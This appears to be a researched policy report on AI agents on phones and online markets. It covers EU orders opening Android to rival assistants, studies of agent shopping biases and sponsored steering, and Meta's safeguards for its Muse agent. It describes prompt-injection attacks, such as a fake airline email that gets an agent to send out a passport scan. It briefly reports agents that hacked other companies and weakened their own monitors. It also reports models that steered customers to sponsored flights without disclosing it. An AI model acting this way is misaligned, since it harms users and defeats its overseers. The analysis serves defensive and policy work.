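An agent that can access any website may still be able to do little on its user's phone, because the operating system controls which apps can listen for a voice command, see the screen or work inside other apps. Google and Apple make the two main phone operating systems, and each also offers its own AI assistant. In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that its own assistant, Gemini, has. Apple is in a similar dispute with the Commission and has kept its new assistant off European iPhones.

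### What the operating system controls

Android runs each ordinary app, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, in a sandbox that stops it from freely reading other apps' data or operating them. Gemini has deeper access. It responds to "Hey Google", can use what is on the screen, and can open another app in the background and work through it step by step.

Suppose the airline had announced the cancelled flight by text message instead of email. An assistant with Gemini's access could read the message, open the airline's app in the background and look for a seat on another flight. A rival confined to its sandbox could not read the message until the traveller copied it in.

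Connectors narrow this gap by letting a dot, which works from the cloud, reach mail and calendars without going through the phone. But many apps have no connector, and some data exists only on the phone. Voice activation also matters because someone who is driving or cooking will probably use whichever assistant answers when they speak.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the Commission's decision, describes activation, information, action and computing power as stages of one loop. A rival that lacks access at any stage cannot realistically compete with Gemini. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Mobile Trilemma* (2026) adds that a platform's owner can reserve the best combination of privacy, security and convenience for itself, so that its rivals look worse partly because of rules the owner wrote.

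### The Commission's order to Google

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that puts duties on gatekeepers, requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the hardware and software features that Android controls. The European Commission designated Android under the act in 2023. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must carry out this duty, and it adopted the final decision on 16 July. The decision is binding but carries no fine, because specification proceedings do not assess whether a company has broken the law.

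The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features. For five of them, Google may require a rival to obtain certification first.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|:---:|
| Home button | Open when the user holds the button down | no |
| Wake word | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even with the screen off | no |
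| Stored app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and choose to share | yes |
| Context-aware help | Use the screen, location and other signals to make suggestions | yes |
| Live sensor data | Receive sound, camera images and screen contents as they change | no |
| App functions | Send a message or schedule a meeting through another app | yes |
| Screen automation | Operate an app in a separate window, as a person would | yes |
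| System settings | Change the brightness or turn off Bluetooth | yes |
| Built-in AI models | Use models already on the phone on the same terms as Google's services | no |
| Its own AI models | Install and run models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | no |
| Background running | Keep working when the user is not looking at it | no |

Google must provide all this for free on every manufacturer's Android phones. It cannot reserve access for the user's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get that function as soon as Google's own services do. Users decide which assistants to install and what each may access. Other companies' apps can decline to offer functions to assistants, but Google must open eight of its own apps to them, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps. The decision binds only Google, so it does not settle whether a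 shop such as Amazon may keep agents out of its app.

Google must make the changes in Android 18 and no later than 1 August 2027. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) tells users to expect them "as of July 2027". Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their wake words at once. A companion decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with other search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search, from January 2027.

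Google has appealed both decisions to the EU General Court, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. It argues that Android is already open to other services, Euronews reports in *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026).

### Who certifies the rivals

Google must publish draft certification terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment can take at most four weeks. The terms can cover privacy, security and device integrity, but Google cannot add commercial requirements. Independent certifiers can also assess an assistant, and Google's own services must meet the same conditions.

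Wolters Kluwer's analysis finds that this leaves Google with a lot of power over its competitors. The five features are roughly the ones a rival needs most, because they let it understand what the user is doing and act on it. Google approves the independent certifiers and can revoke certifications. It can also suspend an assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause serious and immediate harm. Some conditions are vague. For example, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", but there is no agreed way to measure this.

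The Commission was stricter with Apple in its March 2025 decision on headphones, watches and other connected devices. It wrote that a gatekeeper cannot choose which outside companies benefit from Article 6(7), or exclude them merely because it does not trust them. Wolters Kluwer thinks the Commission most likely changed its approach because it considers agents riskier than headphones. That distinction seems sensible, but outsiders will find it hard to check how Google uses its discretion, because the final decision routinely requires a publishable version of only the last progress report on each feature. The April draft would have required one for every report.

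### Google's security objection

Kleidermacher and Liderman, who work on Android security at Google, make the company's case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (2026). They argue that the current system already balances competition and safety, because tens of millions of people use rival assistants in sandboxes every day and phone manufacturers can give deeper access to partners they have vetted. They also argue that Google and the manufacturers answer to customers for the safety of the whole phone, whereas an outside developer has less reason to protect it.

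Their most specific complaint is about live sensor data. Certification does not apply to it, so any app could ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen, which spyware makers want. Users can also choose to let an uncertified service use the other protected features. A scammer posing as a bank could persuade someone to install an uncertified "security assistant" and let it automate the screen. The app could then operate the person's real banking app in the background.

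Kleidermacher and Liderman also warn that prompt injection can manipulate an agent even if its developer is honest, and that security standards for agents are still at an early stage. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute published its basic security standard for AI in December 2025, but the standard does not yet cover risks specific to agents. Ashwini Rao, whose security company Eydle supports Google's position, expects people to tire of consent requests because an agent's tasks have so many steps.

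The post also points to a conflict with another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to make products secure by design. A manufacturer should therefore expose as little of a device as possible to attack, while the Digital Markets Act requires Google to open powerful functions to outsiders. Google wants independent certifiers to advise it, but wants to make the final decision on approving, suspending or removing an assistant.

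Twelve outside security specialists signed the post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, so stricter certification could bring them business, though they also know the subject well. Google's complaint about losing control over certification looks overstated, since it already approves the certifiers and can suspend or remove a dangerous assistant. The objection to uncertified access to the microphone and screen is stronger. The Commission refused Google's request to restrict this access, saying rivals would get only what Google's own services have, but Google may ask again.

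The International Center for Law & Economics' *Europe's Privacy Paradox* compares the two July decisions. The Commission protected anonymised search data with audits and screening, but left messages, microphones and screens to what the article calls "a checkbox". That description is fair for live sensor data but less accurate for messages that an assistant reads from an app's stored data, because Google can require certification for that access unless the user opts out.

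### The reply, and a way to test the objection

Colville (2026), an analyst at the Open Markets Institute's European branch, replies in *Google and Apple’s Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-in on Security and Privacy* that both companies profit from making openness look dangerous. He wrote in June, before the final decision. He accepts that a more open system gives attackers more opportunities, but points out that desktop computers have let people install software with deep access for decades without a general collapse in security. Spyware has also got into Google's and Apple's app stores, and researchers have found security flaws in Gemini.

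The desktop comparison shows that openness can be tolerable, but most of the decades it covers came before agents that read strangers' messages and act on them. OpenClaw has deep access to its users' computers, and attackers have already exploited it. Colville also takes the companies' intense lobbying as a sign that the rules threaten their control. He may be right, but a company that sincerely feared a wave of fraud would also lobby hard. He wants the risks assessed by regulators and independent experts, who do not stand to gain from the outcome.

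*Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026) proposes tests for judging a company's security objections to giving rival assistants access to its phones. The tests must be able to confirm an objection as well as reject it, whatever the company's motive for raising it. For example, if a user had asked an assistant to rearrange a meeting, testers would send the assistant a malicious invitation, try to get it to pass data to a service the user had not approved, and withdraw its permission to read the calendar partway through. They would record which safeguards worked and give the sensitive details to certifiers and the European Commission. Google's assistant would go through the same tests wherever it has comparable abilities.

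Testing Gemini too makes the results much more informative. If a rival sends data to the attacker and Gemini does not, Google has a good reason to withhold certification. If both fail, the danger comes from what agents can do on a phone, and Google would have to explain why Gemini should keep its access. Bologa also notes that a rival may protect privacy better than Google, for instance by processing data on the phone, but only if it can access the same calendar.

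These tests would catch careless developers more reliably than dishonest ones. A criminal's app can behave well until it has its certificate. Even an honest company may switch its assistant to a new language model a month after certification, and the old test results may no longer apply. Certifiers would have to repeat the tests after major changes, and Google would still need its power of suspension. Bologa also wants independent experts to check whether scammers can exploit the option to skip certification.

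### Apple's dispute with the Commission

The Android decision does not bind Apple, but Apple expects the Commission to want something similar for the iPhone. Apple (2026) opposed the draft Android measures in a submission to the Commission in May. It argued that users cannot meaningfully manage lasting permissions for many apps, and that encryption cannot protect data from an app that already has permission to read it. The Commission later allowed certification for five features, which addresses part of this criticism.

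Apple proposed that a trusted agent inside the operating system should handle requests from other assistants. To rebook a flight, for example, a rival would ask Apple's agent for the booking reference and receive only that, without searching the inbox. This is close to least privilege, but it would make every rival depend on a competitor's software. If Apple's agent were slow or misunderstood the request, the rival would look bad. The rival would also miss useful emails it did not know to ask for.

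In June 2026, Apple announced that Siri AI would not come to European iPhones and iPads with that year's new operating systems. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blames regulators for rejecting all its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. The Commission blames Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Apple gave no date for a European launch (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*), and the two sides were still at odds in July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026).

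Siri AI is missing from some Apple devices in Europe, but Apple planned to release it there on Macs and Vision headsets. Colville asks why Apple allows other companies' AI systems on Macs if they are so dangerous, and why it could not let iPhone users decide what each assistant may access. He suspects Apple is using the delay to turn its customers against the law. Apple had earlier withheld live translation for AirPods from the EU, then released it there.

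The delay hurts Apple, since its European customers go without a feature it has advertised. But Apple reads Article 6(7) as covering only features that a gatekeeper's own services can already use. On that reading, Apple has less to share if it keeps Siri AI off European iPhones. Users there would then have neither Apple's new assistant nor a rival with equally deep access.

### What to measure once Android opens

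Google's share of assistant use on European Android phones is an obvious measure, but it could fall without helping small companies. Suppose Gemini handles 70% of assistants' tasks on these phones, ChatGPT 15%, Muse 10% and five small assistants 1% each. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results, which here gives

70² + 15² + 10² + 5 × 1² = 5,230.

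If Gemini then falls to 40% while Muse rises to 35% and ChatGPT to 20%, the total drops to 3,230. Users have more real alternatives on their phones, but the five small assistants still have 1% each. Since Meta and OpenAI already send most of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security observes, the change could strengthen their position across all devices. Researchers would therefore need to track the small assistants separately, counting how many apply for certification, how many pass and how many Google suspends.

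Comparing Europe with countries where Google keeps the old restrictions would help separate the effect of the order from the general growth of agents. The deadline for simultaneous wake words is later, which allows a second comparison. If people start using a second assistant only once both can listen for their wake words at the same time, how people activate an assistant probably matters more than its access to apps.

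The useful measure of harm is the number of frauds, data leaks and unwanted actions per million tasks, counted separately for Gemini, certified rivals and uncertified assistants doing similar work. If most of the harm came from uncertified assistants, the Commission could restrict the option to skip certification and leave the rest of the order in place. If certified rivals caused much more harm than Gemini on the same tasks, Google's objection would be largely right. Even if every rival were as safe as Gemini, total harm could rise because more people would have an agent with deep access to their phone.

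## Whose interests agents serve when they choose among sellers

An assistant that can open every app on a phone still has to choose among sellers. Suppose it buys the $104 kettle from the earlier example, although another shop sells the same kettle for $100. The assistant may be biased towards whatever comes first on the page. The seller may have swayed it by calling the kettle the nation's favourite. Or the assistant's owner may have told it to favour sellers that pay a commission. The user pays $4 too much in each case, but the remedies differ. Better training can reduce a bias, but an owner that earns $8.32 from the sale has little reason to train the assistant to stop favouring sellers that pay commission.

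### Biases of the agent's own

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measures how agents choose products in a mock online shop. An agent looked at a page of products and bought one. The researchers shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and added labels at random, so the labels carried no information about quality. They recorded nearly 4,000 choices each from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

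Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all preferred cheaper products with better ratings and more reviews, but position also had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller that moved from the second row to the first could roughly double its price without losing sales. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it could raise its price by only about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which also remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

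Labels also affected which products agents chose. If an agent would normally pick a product 10% of the time, an "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised this to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. A shop can therefore use its endorsements to influence agents it doesn't own.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues had agents for up to 100 customers deal with agents for 300 invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a certain dish, outdoor seating and live music, and a purchase was worth nothing to the customer unless it met every requirement. The customer's agent could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

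When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search tool, increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Agents chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third.

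This is a problem for the moving example, where the agent's advantage came from comparing forty quotes. An agent that accepted the first quote would pay $500 on average, more than the $487.50 total for the customer who phoned three firms. Every customer's agent in Microsoft's market had instructions to get the best deal, so these losses came from poor judgement rather than divided loyalty.

Evidence of position bias in tests from 2026 is more mixed. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with data on real shoppers. The agents looked at more listings than people did, and a listing's rank had less effect on whether they looked at it. Position influenced the final choice mainly when the model was set to low reasoning effort, a setting that makes it reason less before answering. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026),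 most models were nearly neutral. Across all models, a hotel in fifth place was only 3.7 percentage points less likely to be recommended than one in first place, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, gave the first hotel an advantage of about 26 points. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) also reports low position bias in most models and more in people.

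In the revised version of their paper, Allouah and colleagues find that agents have improved at simple tasks with one clearly best product but still have strong position biases, which differ between companies and model versions. In a later poster with the same title, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues reported tests of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and again found that the effect of position varied by model. Wadi and Ma's result also makes the agent's owner partly responsible for the bias. More reasoning takes more computing power, so a company that offers its agent for free has a reason to limit reasoning, and the user may never learn which reasoning setting the agent used.

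### Sellers who write for agents

Sellers can exploit an agent's habits without hacking anything. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured in money how much one sentence in a product description can sway an agent. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase is what the sentence is worth to the seller.

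In 113,472 trials with seven models, each of six kinds of wording led the models to choose a product at least 95% of the time when prices were equal. Differences between the wordings appeared only when the researchers raised the prices. The weakest offset a price premium of 1.6%, and the strongest offset 21.4%. With the strongest, a seller could charge about $121 for the kettle and still win half the sales against an identical one at $100. The user would pay about $21 extra, more than five times the $4 lost to steering.

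Some of these sentences might help an honest agent. A product "chosen by over 10,000 customers" may be a safe choice, if the claim is true. But the agents also responded to wording that added no information. One product was described as kept by nine out of ten buyers, and the other as returned by one in ten. These mean the same thing, yet the first wording was worth one of the largest premiums in the experiment.

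Sellers can also use an AI model to write their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues asked one to rewrite a product's description for an AI buyer without inventing any features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but a few had large effects. A phone case gained 23.6 percentage points of market share with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a mouse pad gained 21.8 with GPT-4.1.

Some businesses in Microsoft's market tried to manipulate customers' agents by claiming false awards, spreading rumours of food poisoning at their competitors or planting instructions for the agents. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to fool, and they often made all of their payments to the business that had planted instructions.

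An agent may still be harder to fool than the user who would otherwise choose. *The Illusion of Choice* compares how people and agents make decisions using an AI system that draws on poisoned sources and has instructions to present the evidence misleadingly. The manipulation lowered people's accuracy by up to 50 percentage points and agents' accuracy by up to 28, though the setting was artificial and the decisions had known right answers.

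Agents may also reveal too much to sellers. In an experiment in *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, 2026), an agent shopped for a consumer using a written profile of them. The seller's side could estimate the most the consumer would pay, almost dollar for dollar, from the conversation alone. Alavi and Nozari conclude that instructions cannot prevent this, because the agent reveals the consumer's budget by representing the consumer well. They propose changing the system's design instead, which would make the agent match its user's tastes somewhat less closely.

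### Steering by the owner

An agent can favour products from the company that made it without being instructed to. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* describes a test in which coding agents chose which company's AI tools to build into a program. Claude picked tools from its maker, Anthropic, more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex picked OpenAI's almost every time. When told that the other company's tools were better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. The agents may simply be repeating familiar examples from their training data. Whatever the cause, a customer can end up paying for a less suitable tool, and an outsider would struggle to prove whether the bias was intended.

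The best evidence on deliberate steering comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models. Each model played a flight-booking assistant whose owner earned commissions from randomly chosen airlines. The owner's instructions suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. When a customer asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and a similar one at little more than half the price.

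Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer asked to book with an airline that paid no commission, and every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. The last column of the table gives the share of those cases in which the assistant did not disclose the sponsorship, averaged across the conditions tested.

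| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Did not disclose sponsorship |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the expensive flight least often of these five models, but when it mentioned a sponsored alternative, it almost never disclosed that the airline was paying. The models did not lie about prices, times or stopovers, but some described the sponsored flight more favorably, and some left out the price.

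The models also recommended the expensive flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poorer (49%). The size of the commission had a less consistent effect. In Allouah and colleagues' shop, a "Sponsored" label on the page made agents less likely to buy. Sponsorship had the opposite effect when it was mentioned in the owner's instructions, which developers train models to follow.

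The travel blog View from the Wing objects that the experiment shows only that models follow instructions, which is usually desirable, and does not show ChatGPT or Claude steering real customers. It adds that the cheapest flight is not always the best, since a wealthier traveller may prefer to pay more for a better airline. This last point is weak because Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so a sponsored airline was no more likely to be a good one. The rest is largely right, since the results show what an owner could get from these models with a gentle hint, and no one has shown that the owners of Muse or Dots give one. But obedience does not fully explain the results, because the same hint produced rates from 28% to 83%, and GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time after the researchers told it to serve only the customer.

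In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. The same request reduced the OpenAI models' rate from 53% to zero. In another test, where the sponsors included lenders, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both promoted a payday lender to a customer in financial trouble in all of their 100 trials.

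The table works because it shows the customer both prices, but a customer who has delegated the whole purchase won't ask for the table.

### Whether users notice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

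| How the sponsored books appeared | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed and identified sponsored books |
|---|---:|---:|
| High in the search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot persuaded openly | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuaded and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

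The last column is an accuracy score that counts people who noticed nothing as zero. Putting sponsored books first in the chatbot's list made no significant difference compared with the search page, so a paid position alone may do little harm. Persuasion had a much larger effect. With labels and a warning, the figure fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop too small to rule out chance.

The books were free, so no one overpaid. When the researchers revealed the sponsorship and offered a dollar in place of the book, only about 5% more people took the money in the persuasion groups than in the others. Many were probably happy with their book. People would mind more about a sponsored flight at twice the price. These readers also saw the alternatives and made the final choice themselves, whereas someone whose agent buys a product for them sees only that product.

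### One model, many shoppers

A bias that hardly matters for one shopper can reshape a market when millions use the same model. Suppose a million people each buy one of five equally good kettles. Without agents, they split evenly, and each kettle sells 200,000. If 600,000 of them use agents that run on one model, which picks kettle A half the time and each of the others 12.5% of the time, and the rest still split evenly, kettle A sells 380,000 and each of the others 155,000.

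If an update makes kettle B the model's favourite, A's sales fall 59% to 155,000, even though A's price and quality haven't changed. Suppose instead that the 600,000 shoppers were divided equally among five models, each with a different favourite. Each kettle would sell 200,000, and if the model that favoured A switched to B, A's sales would fall by only 45,000.

In their mock shop, Allouah and colleagues found that agents often concentrated on a few products and ignored others entirely, and that a new model version could drastically change which products they chose. Different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out, but agents running the same model tend to share its mistakes. Muse sends more than half of the agent requests that HUMAN Security observes, so a seller that finds a sentence that persuades Muse's model could win customers everywhere at once. An agent's owner could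 have a similarly wide effect by adding one line to its instructions, though a company that corrects a bias also corrects it for all its users.

### The shop's own assistant

The flight-booking assistant in Wu and colleagues' experiment and the bookshop chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' were narrow assistants with no access to anyone's email or calendar. They could still steer customers because the conflict of interest comes from how the owner makes money, not from how much the agent can access.

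Amazon's Rufus, which answers shoppers' questions and suggests products inside Amazon's store, is the best-known real example. Amazon has since added Alexa for Shopping, which it calls a "personalized, agentic AI assistant", according to a page cited in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026). Bansal and colleagues class Rufus as an agent that helps businesses answer customers, not one that shops for the customer. Wu and colleagues argue that such assistants also have to balance the customer's satisfaction against the company's profit, so the same tests should apply to them.

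Amazon has shown advertisements in Rufus, but there is little public evidence on how often they change what people buy. In October 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that customers who used Rufus while shopping were 60% more likely to complete a purchase, and that Rufus was on course to add more than $10 billion a year in sales. The 60% figure does not measure the effect of Rufus, because someone who asks which kettle is quietest has probably already decided to buy one. To measure the effect, Amazon would have to offer Rufus to a random half of its customers and compare the two groups. Even then, higher sales would benefit Amazon but would not show that customers had bought the right kettle at a good price.

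A shop's assistant is easier to guard against than a disloyal personal agent, because people can guess whom it works for and may treat its advice as they would a salesperson's. However, the warning in the e-book experiment had only a small effect, which suggests that this caution offers limited protection once a conversation has begun.

### What a duty of loyalty would cover

Whitt and Hubbard want the law to require agents to act in their users' interests. Judges would then have to decide what loyalty means in a particular purchase. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) translates duties from American agency law into events a program can check for in an agent's records. An agent breaks its duty of loyalty if it accepts terms worse than the user's current limit, and its duty of confidentiality if it reveals that limit. It must also stay within its authority, make no false claims and pursue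 available remedies when the other side stonewalls.

Rules this precise are easy to test, but an agent can follow them and still harm the user. An agent that chose the $390 flight over the $210 one for the commission would still be within the traveller's $400 limit. The benchmark separately reports how good a deal the agent got. A court would need to make a similar comparison and decide how far an agent should search before it buys.

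Agents also have to stay loyal to their users while talking to someone else. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that developers mostly train and test agents in conversations with only one person, whom the agent should help. An agent negotiating a phone bill has to be polite to the company's representative without helping them the way it helps its user, and ordinary tests don't measure this.

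The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if models are too complex for anyone to guarantee loyalty, as AI companies might claim, that is an argument against releasing the agents rather than against regulating them. This is convincing for commissions, since a company can refuse them or keep them out of the agent's instructions without understanding how the model works. It is less convincing for the habit of taking the first offer, which nobody chose and which human shoppers may share. For such biases, a duty to test the agent and correct serious faults would be more realistic than a guarantee.

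### Telling users who pays

The Open Markets Institute proposes that policymakers ensure either that agents work for users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation. American law already partly addresses the second. Wu and colleagues note that a ranking which looks objective but depends on undisclosed payments may count as deceptive under the Federal Trade Commission Act, so some of the behaviour they observed could be illegal in a real product.

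Disclosure takes little effort, and it lets users and journalists ask questions. But the e-book experiment suggests that labels do little to weaken persuasion, and an agent that buys without showing any options leaves nothing to label. Even honest labels would miss some steering. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines an assistant that steers users by choosing what to ask. Suppose the sponsored kettle boils fastest but is very noisy. The assistant asks how much speed matters and never mentions noise. A separate program then recommends the best match for the user's answers. That program has no information about the sponsorship, so it can truthfully report that no payment influenced its ranking.

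Investigators as well as users should be able to see what sellers pay the company that runs an agent. The company could file its commission agreements with a regulator and keep records of the questions its agent asked and the sellers it considered.

### Testing from outside

Allouah and colleagues propose public dashboards that would show how strongly each agent responds to position, price, ratings and labels. Buecheler and colleagues have released their method for others to reuse. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) have done the same in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, and their experiments on consumer choice also found that agents' choices were strongly biased, even though agents don't have the mental limits that produce many human biases.

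*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) observes that researchers have usually sent their own queries to a model through its programming interface, whereas customers use a finished product. This is a serious gap, because Muse's shopping instructions and Meta's catalogue could matter more than any bias in the underlying model. Testing the product is harder, because memory and personal data affect the answers and the company that owns it might recognise a test account.

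Results also go out of date quickly. Maier and colleagues measured a 45% rate of sponsored recommendations for GPT-4o, while Wu and colleagues' earlier figures implied about 71%. Maier and colleagues suspect that OpenAI changed the model in between. Small technical choices can also distort results. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the measured rate was only 4.7% because the model grading the answers ran out of tokens before giving a verdict.

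An outside tester would therefore have to test the actual product and repeat the tests after every major update. The tester should compare sellers that pay commission with sellers that don't, as well as check whether the size of the commission predicts the agent's choice, because Wu and colleagues' models generally favoured sponsors but responded inconsistently to commission rates. The most direct test would be to give an agent the same request twice, with the same kettles at the same prices, and change only which shop pays the agent's owner.

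## Whether broad access can be made safe

An agent that reliably finds its user the lowest price can still send the user's passport to a stranger. Every developer's models sometimes treat text in an email as an instruction, so companies surround the model with other software that limits the damage. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes in some detail how Meta does this. Sheasha writes that Meta's staff began using the agent in early 2026, and that giving it their inboxes and letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned". Meta therefore designed the system on the assumption that the agent may be under attack.

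### A separate computer for each user

Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud with its own browser, memory and storage. The machine holds the user's files and the login details for every connected service, and other people's agents cannot reach it. This separation guards against a bug or an attack that would let one customer's agent read another customer's mail.

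Meta also keeps the agent, its working files and the programs it runs inside a sealed compartment on the machine, with the most sensitive data and the software that checks the agent's actions outside it. Even an agent with full administrator rights inside the compartment has no special rights outside it, so it cannot inspect the programs that monitor it or change the machine's network settings. The same limits apply to a malicious program that the agent downloads by mistake.

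The division also matters if the agent itself gets around its safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed cases of their agents hacking other companies and weakening the systems that monitored the agents, according to *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters investigation (Paul, 2026).

But the compartment does not keep the agent away from data it needs. To deal with a cancelled flight, Muse has to read the inbox and write to the hotel, and an attacker can misuse both abilities by planting an instruction. Meta worked with service providers on the first connectors, but Muse can extend its reach by writing its own for other services that have a programming interface.

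### A planted instruction, step by step

Another safeguard is a separate set of models that checks the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of prompt injection. If these models recognise the hidden request for a passport scan in the fake airline email from the earlier example, Muse may never act on it. They will miss some attacks, though, so Willison's objection to a filter that catches 95% of attacks applies here too.

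If Muse does obey the request, keeping passwords away from the model doesn't help, because Muse already has permission to send mail.

The message must then pass through Sentinel, a separate program that checks whatever the agent tries to send to the internet. According to SiliconANGLE, Sentinel looks for a policy that allows the action. If it finds none, the user receives an approval request. Meta sends this request without passing it through the model, so planted text cannot change its wording.

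Whether Sentinel stops the passport scan therefore depends on what the traveller has allowed. If Muse may email only the hotel, a message to an unknown address matches no policy, and the traveller gets a warning. But if the traveller has let Muse email anyone, there is no obvious reason Sentinel would stop this message. Matt Robb, the blogger whose home address Muse sent to a buyer, had chosen "always allow".

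Approval requests also work only if users read them, and Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of them. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent with access as broad as Muse's needs either human approval or another reliable check, which Meta is trying to provide with Sentinel.

Other safeguards limit the harm once an action has gone through. A thief who steals a single-use card number from a shop cannot spend it again, although the card doesn't stop Muse from buying the wrong thing. Link's purchase protection covers lost or damaged goods and offers free returns on eligible purchases, so it is more useful for household goods than for hotel bookings. Meta also gives users a complete record of what Muse has done and plans to do. A traveller who checks the plans can stop a bad booking before Muse makes it. The record would also show that the passport scan had gone to a stranger,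 but the traveller could not get the scan back.

Other developers also combine several kinds of defence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes security practices that the industry is starting to share, covering the model, its guardrails, the software that runs the agent and the tools the agent uses. The brief presents security work as an effort to keep pace with the agents, and lists technical problems that need more research.

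### What Meta and its contractors can see

Muse's safeguards run on machines that Meta controls. Meta's rules bar the company from looking at users' data in Muse, but it could technically do so. At Muse's launch in September, Meta promised a Confidential VM for "later this year". It would encrypt the whole machine, including the user's conversations, with a key that only the user holds. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that it had shipped.

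Such a machine is hard to build because Muse works while its user is asleep, and software generally has to decrypt data before it can use it. Meta would probably need hardware that lets the agent read the data but prevents the company from reading it. Meta's WhatsApp already has a system of this kind, which lets an AI model summarise encrypted messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit before the system's launch found several flaws that undermined WhatsApp's privacy protections. Meta has fixed them all, but the auditors warn that every input the hardware fails to check can become another flaw.

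Muse also sends some data to a language model outside its machine, so the new version would have to protect the data there too.

Encryption of this kind would protect users from Meta, but it would do little against malicious instructions in a stranger's email. Muse has to read the passport scan to use it, so an attacker who can direct Muse can also get the scan. Encryption also can't protect details that Meta passes on to people. Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports*, describes internal posts showing that contractors had placed some of Muse's phone calls, which worried some of Meta's staff. Someone who asks Muse to call a clinic may not expect another person to learn about the appointment.

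### Signal messages, bank balances and an Airbnb booking

Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse since its launch. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that she had not given Muse access to other apps.

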